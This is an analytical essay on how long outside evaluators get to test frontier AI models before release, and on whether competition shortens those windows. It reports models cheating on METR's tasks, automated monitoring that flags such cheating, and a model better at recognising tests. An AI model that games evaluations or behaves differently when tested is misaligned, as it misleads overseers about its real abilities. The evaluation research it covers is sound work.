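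Some developers report much longer windows. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Google said that one outside tester of Gemini 2.5 Pro had continuous access for three to five weeks, and xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok 4. Neither company named its testers, so outsiders cannot check these figures with them. The institute found no mention of outside testing before release for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

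### What a window doesn't measure

These figures may not be typical, because miclchen could include only published testing windows. METR's (2026) report on GPT-5.6, for example, listed several kinds of access, including the final version and the model's unedited reasoning, but gave no dates. Companies may be more willing to publish windows that make them look careful, in which case the usual window is shorter than six days. But GPT-4.5's card suggests that OpenAI was willing to publish a short one.

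METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows that evaluators may spend only a small part of a testing window on the final model. METR got an early checkpoint on November 4, 2025, and a newer one on November 7. On November 11, OpenAI told METR that the newer one was final. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally run the tests again. METR collected nearly all of its published results after that warning, and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14. METR also waited five days for OpenAI to answer its most important questions about how the company had trained and was using the model.

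The two-week window included about two days between the warning and the first draft. The earlier work was still useful because METR could get its tests running and study where the early checkpoint failed. But someone who read only "two weeks" would overestimate how long METR had spent testing the finished model.

Automation causes the opposite error, because testers can now do more in a short window than they used to. METR used GPT-5 to look for cheating in 385 of the new model's attempts. GPT-5 flagged 27, and people who read those found that 14 were actual cheating. Without the automatic check, they would have had to read all 385 to be equally thorough. A week in late 2025 may therefore have allowed more testing than a month in 2023, at least on questions METR already knew how to ask.

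The same tests became much less useful over the following seven months. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes if METR counted cheating as failure and 3 hours 50 minutes if it counted cheating as success. For GPT-5.6, the two figures were about 11 hours and more than 270 hours. METR didn't consider any of its figures for GPT-5.6 a robust measurement. It needed harder tasks and a model that didn't cheat on them, so another week of running the same tasks would hardly have helped.

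Evaluators also learn from what happens after release, which no testing window includes. Five weeks after Opus 4.6 launched, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the model and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. But METR said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic didn't have that evidence when it decided to release the model.

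### A new model every few weeks

A test lasting 20 business days is hard to fit between releases. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out 29 days after GPT-5.1, so a test of that length would have had to begin the day after GPT-5.1's release. Some gaps have been longer, such as the 64 days between GPT-5.5 and the preview of GPT-5.6.

Anthropic's releases came faster still in mid-2026. The company dated its system card for Opus 4.8 May 28, announced Fable 5 on June 9, and dated its cards for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 June 30 and July 24. The gaps were 12, 21 and 24 days. An evaluator that spent four weeks on each model would usually have been testing one or two Anthropic models at once, not counting other companies' models.

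Most of these models weren't Anthropic's strongest. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 says the model didn't advance the frontier beyond what Anthropic's most capable model could already do. The Sonnet 5 system card makes a similar statement, and the Opus 5 card says that model wasn't more capable overall than Fable 5. If Anthropic tested Fable 5 well, a short test of Opus 5's dangerous abilities could be enough.

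In July 2026 some testers complained that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. That may be true of their own work, but testing windows of about a week go back at least to September 2024. A week may not be enough, partly because testers say they often share one connection to the model, with a cap on usage, and can spend part of the window waiting.

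Harder tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a good new hacking test would need flaws that nobody had published. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and governments such as Russia's and North Korea's also bid for them.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said evaluators get short windows and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily: "As a result, you have to stay on their good side." An evaluator who demands four weeks may get none next time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks the debate about testing time before release is partly out of date, because a badly behaved model can already do harm during training or internal tests.

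### When should a developer stop testing?

A simple calculation shows how a rival can shorten testing even at a company that takes harm seriously. The numbers are invented and only the pattern matters. Suppose that a developer would suffer an expected harm of 100 units if it released a model untested, from lawsuits, lost customers and repairs. Each day of testing removes about a tenth of the harm that remains. Each day of delay costs half a unit in lost sales. After *t* days, the developer's total cost is

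100e^(−0.1*t*) + 0.5*t*.

The developer should stop testing when another day would save less than it costs. That happens on day 30, when the remaining harm is 5 units and one more day would remove about half a unit.

Now suppose that there is a 5% chance each day that a rival launches first, and that the developer would lose 30 units if this happened. Each day of waiting then adds an expected loss of 1.5 units, bringing the daily total to 2. The developer stops on day 16, when the remaining harm is 20, four times as much as before. This is slightly too early, because if the rival launches first, the developer can then test without that risk. Allowing for this moves the best day to about 18.

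If the developer knows the rival will launch just after day 20, it has two sensible choices. Launching on day 20 leaves a harm of 13.5 and adds a delay penalty of 10, for a total of 23.5. Waiting until day 30 brings the total to about 20, plus whatever the developer loses by launching second. Launching first is better if that loss exceeds about 3.6.

| Situation | Best day to launch | Remaining harm |
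|---|---|---|
| No rival | 30 | 5 |
| 5% chance each day of losing 30 to a rival | 16 | 20 |
| Rival due just after day 20, loss above 3.6 | 20 | 13.5 |
| Rival has already launched | 30 | 5 |

With 30 units at stake, the developer tests for longer when it knows the rival's date than when it has to guess. A conference that Google announces months ahead may therefore shorten testing less than a rumour that Google could launch any day.

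Once the rival has launched, the developer no longer has the motive of launching first, but it may still have to hurry if customers are leaving. If the loss from each day of delay doubles from half a unit to one, the best launch day moves from 30 to 23, and the remaining harm is 10. GPT-5.2 fits this case better, because Gemini 3 was already out when OpenAI reportedly changed the launch date.

The calculation counts only harm to the developer. Suppose the public as a whole suffers four times as much harm and loses the same half unit for each day of delay. The best day for the public would then be day 44, so the developer would stop testing two weeks too early even without a rival.

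Nobody outside the companies knows the cost of a day's delay, but sales data give some idea. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) found in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* that the typical leading model sold through the OpenRouter marketplace lost half its share of revenue in twelve weeks and 96% in a year. Newer models from other companies took about four fifths of what it lost. Price cuts had almost no effect.

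A model's revenue share declines because rivals release new models, so a delayed launch loses the weeks when its share would have been highest. At the average rate that Zhang and colleagues measured, a one-week delay reduces the revenue share a model would earn over its life by about 7%, and a four-week delay reduces it by about 24%. The loss in revenue is smaller because the whole market was growing very fast. The typical leading model still on sale after a year was earning about as much as at the start. If revenue stayed level for the sixteen months that a model usually stays on sale, a four-week delay would lose about 6% of it. The developer also keeps selling its previous model during the delay.

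OpenRouter's customers switch more easily than most, so a developer that delays a release probably loses less market share elsewhere. The loss also depends on what people use the model for. In programming, a leading model lost half its share in nine weeks, but in role-play this took seven months, and in translation the share didn't fall at all.

### Models of a race

A developer's rivals make the same calculation, and each may slow down or speed up in response to the others. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and Altman and other leaders soon supported the idea. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

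In this model, each of two companies chooses how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than full speed. While the better of the two companies' AI systems is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits, and the chance of one can grow as the gap widens. A company's profit rises with its own progress and falls, by less, with its rival's.

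Suppose both companies' profits would grow by 20% a year if they raced and by 10% if they kept pace with safety research. If racing carried the same risk of disaster each year, it would pay them better only if that risk was below about 10%. Above that, both would prefer to slow down together. But each would also like to be ahead, so they may race anyway.

Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low, both companies race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and they settle into a safe pace. At levels of risk in between, either outcome can last, because each company does what it expects the other to do. A safe pace is easier to sustain when safety research is faster or the companies are more patient about profits, but even very fast safety research doesn't rule out a race.

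The most relevant result for testing is that cheating on a slowdown becomes more tempting when rivals can see a company's progress only after a delay, because the company can build a bigger lead before they respond. A long period of private testing creates such a delay if the company keeps developing in the meantime. Longer testing windows may therefore work better if developers also tell outsiders what their unreleased models can do.

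Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much gloomier conclusion about the race to build artificial general intelligence. Suppose the first company to deploy it gains 100 units and the second gains nothing. Whoever goes first, there is a one in five chance of a disaster that costs each company 1,000. Going first is then worth −100 on average and going second −200. The risk doesn't affect the choice because each company faces it either way, so going first would still be better by 100 if the disaster cost 10,000.

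The two papers disagree because Tan assumes that a rival will deploy even if a company holds back, so restraint achieves nothing, while Fudenberg and Koh assume that the rival can see the restraint and may match it. Tan suggests reducing the incentive to go first, either by making companies pay for the harm they cause to everyone or by having the winner share the prize.

Neither model describes an ordinary product launch very well. In Tan's model the winner takes everything, but OpenAI and Anthropic both kept selling after they launched on the same morning. A fault in a chatbot also hurts its developer much more than its competitors, so the risk still affects the developer's decision. Fudenberg and Koh model how fast companies develop, not how long they choose to test. Both models are better guides to decisions about training the most dangerous systems than to why GPT-4.5 got a week of testing.

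### Races in the laboratory

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes one version of an experimental game based on a similar race. In each round, two players each choose "safe" or "unsafe" development. A safe choice moves a player forward 1 step, and an unsafe choice moves them 1.5. Players also earn a little each round, and the unsafe choice always earns them more in that round.

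The game lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so players don't know which round will be the last. The player in front wins 100 points, and players who tie share them. But the winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rises with the share of unsafe choices. If every choice was unsafe, the chance is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

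The prize makes a very small lead valuable. In a game of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose safe tie and get 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins by half a step. Even in the riskiest version, that player has only a 10% chance of a setback and can expect about 99 points.

Domingos and Han, who ran the game with people, had planned to compare the two riskier versions and found no clear difference between them. When they explored the data further, they found that unsafe choices were linked to what the opponent had just done, whether the player was ahead or behind, and how the player had started. These links need testing in a new experiment. If companies behave similarly, one hurried launch could lead to several more, even if nobody's view of the danger has changed.

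Pham and colleagues had AI models from seven sources play the game, with two to five players. The models had no common strategy, and some that made unsafe choices equally often responded differently to their opponents. Many could repeat the rules but lost track of the score or miscalculated their likely winnings. Describing the same game differently sometimes changed their choices. Simulated races between AI models are therefore poor evidence of what companies would do, and Pham and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

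### The cases side by side

The real releases can be compared on how good the evidence of rivalry is, whether the date changed, and whether testing did.

| Release | Best evidence that a rival mattered | Change of date | Change in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Anonymous insiders | Ordered 13 days before launch | No window published |
| Llama 2 and 3 | Internal messages about matching GPT-4 | One size of Llama 2 delayed | More red teaming for that size |
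| GPT-4o | Launch on the eve of Google's conference; lawsuits | Moved forward, according to the lawsuits | Final tests squeezed into a week |
| o3 | Anonymous testers | Separate launch announced 12 days ahead | Testers reported having days; METR had three weeks |
| gpt-oss | Altman's public remarks | Delayed by 25 days | More safety tests |
| Free plans in India | Dates, and Jio's choice of partner | None known | None known |
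| GPT-5.2 | Anonymous insiders | Moved forward by less than three weeks | No window published; some faults left for later |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Launch time moved by 15 minutes | None known | Three working days for the UK institute; no sign of a cut |
| GPT-5.5 | Release 16 days after Mythos Preview | None known | SecureBio finished two weeks before launch |
| GPT-5.6 | None; the government asked for limits | Delayed by up to 13 days | Unspecified changes |

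Showing that a rival shortened testing requires evidence that the rival affected the release date and that the date affected the tests. No case has good evidence for both. There is decent evidence that a rival affected GPT-5.2's release date, but OpenAI hasn't published how long outside testers had with the model. For GPT-4o, there is strong evidence that the date affected the tests, but the claim that Google caused the hurry is based mainly on the plaintiffs' account and the timing.

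Meta's internal messages are the best evidence of motive, yet Meta had held back one size of Llama 2 for more red teaming. This shows that a company can want very badly to catch a rival and still delay a release for testing. The delay isn't evidence that rivalry makes companies careful, since Meta launched the other sizes anyway and the messages date from a few months later.

The cases also differ in what the developer would lose by waiting. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss, which had no fixed launch day, but went ahead with GPT-4o, which had one. Two cases can't prove anything, but they suggest a fixed date may matter more than how strongly a company feels about its competitors.

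### Rivalry, habit, cost or small changes

The published testing windows were not clearly shorter when a rival's launch was close. They should have been if rivals' launch dates were the main reason for short windows. METR had three weeks with o3, when OpenAI was under heavy pressure from DeepSeek, Google and others, but only one week with GPT-4.5 two months earlier. The comparison is rough because some rival was almost always about to launch something in these years.

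GPT-5.5 provides a better test. SecureBio studied two versions of the model for eight days, from April 2 to April 9, 2026. OpenAI launched it two weeks later, on April 23, so the launch date didn't force SecureBio to stop when it did. OpenAI may have needed those two weeks to read the results, finish its safeguards and try the model with customers. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that nearly 200 early partners gave feedback before release. But OpenAI could presumably have let SecureBio continue testing at the same time.

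Habit explains the published testing windows fairly well. Access of about a week recurs at both OpenAI and Anthropic, for METR, SecureBio and the UK institute, and for models of very different importance. The obvious explanation is that a nearly finished model becomes available a week or two before launch, and outside tests have to fit into the remaining time. Anthropic described the arrangement for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". Evaluators may then have built their tests to fit in a week, which makes the next short window easier to accept.

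Staffing, budgets and worries about leaks also play a part. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer has to assign staff to look after outside testers, and that companies worry about leaks when they give deeper access. Evaluators also have limited staff and computing budgets. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, it published six reports in 2025 on models it had tested in partnership with developers, but only two in the first eleven months of 2026. During 2026 it also carried out two broader reviews of risks inside AI companies, so some of its time went to work that doesn't appear in a list of testing windows.

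Small changes between models explain some of the differences. METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk incremental improvement and spent less time on it than on GPT-5. GPT-4.5 was weaker than models OpenAI had already released. But o1-preview was a new kind of model and got only six days. The UK institute also had less time with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, although the newer model was better at recognising tests.

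None of these explanations fits Mythos 5.1 well. Anthropic offered the model only to selected American organisations, so the company wasn't rushing to win public users from a rival, and it had worked with the UK institute for years. Restrictions on access to the model seem a more likely reason, though Anthropic may have had others.

Habit and the fact that outside testing is voluntary probably explain the usual one-week window better than any particular rival's launch does. Rivalry may still be behind the habit. Judging from Zhang and colleagues' figures, a developer seems to lose sales to its competitors every week it waits, whether or not one of them is about to launch, and a company with no competitors might have settled on a month. To separate the effect of habit from that of a rival's launch, an outsider would need to know how long a developer had planned to give its testers before it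 heard about the rival's plans, and no developer appears to have published that.
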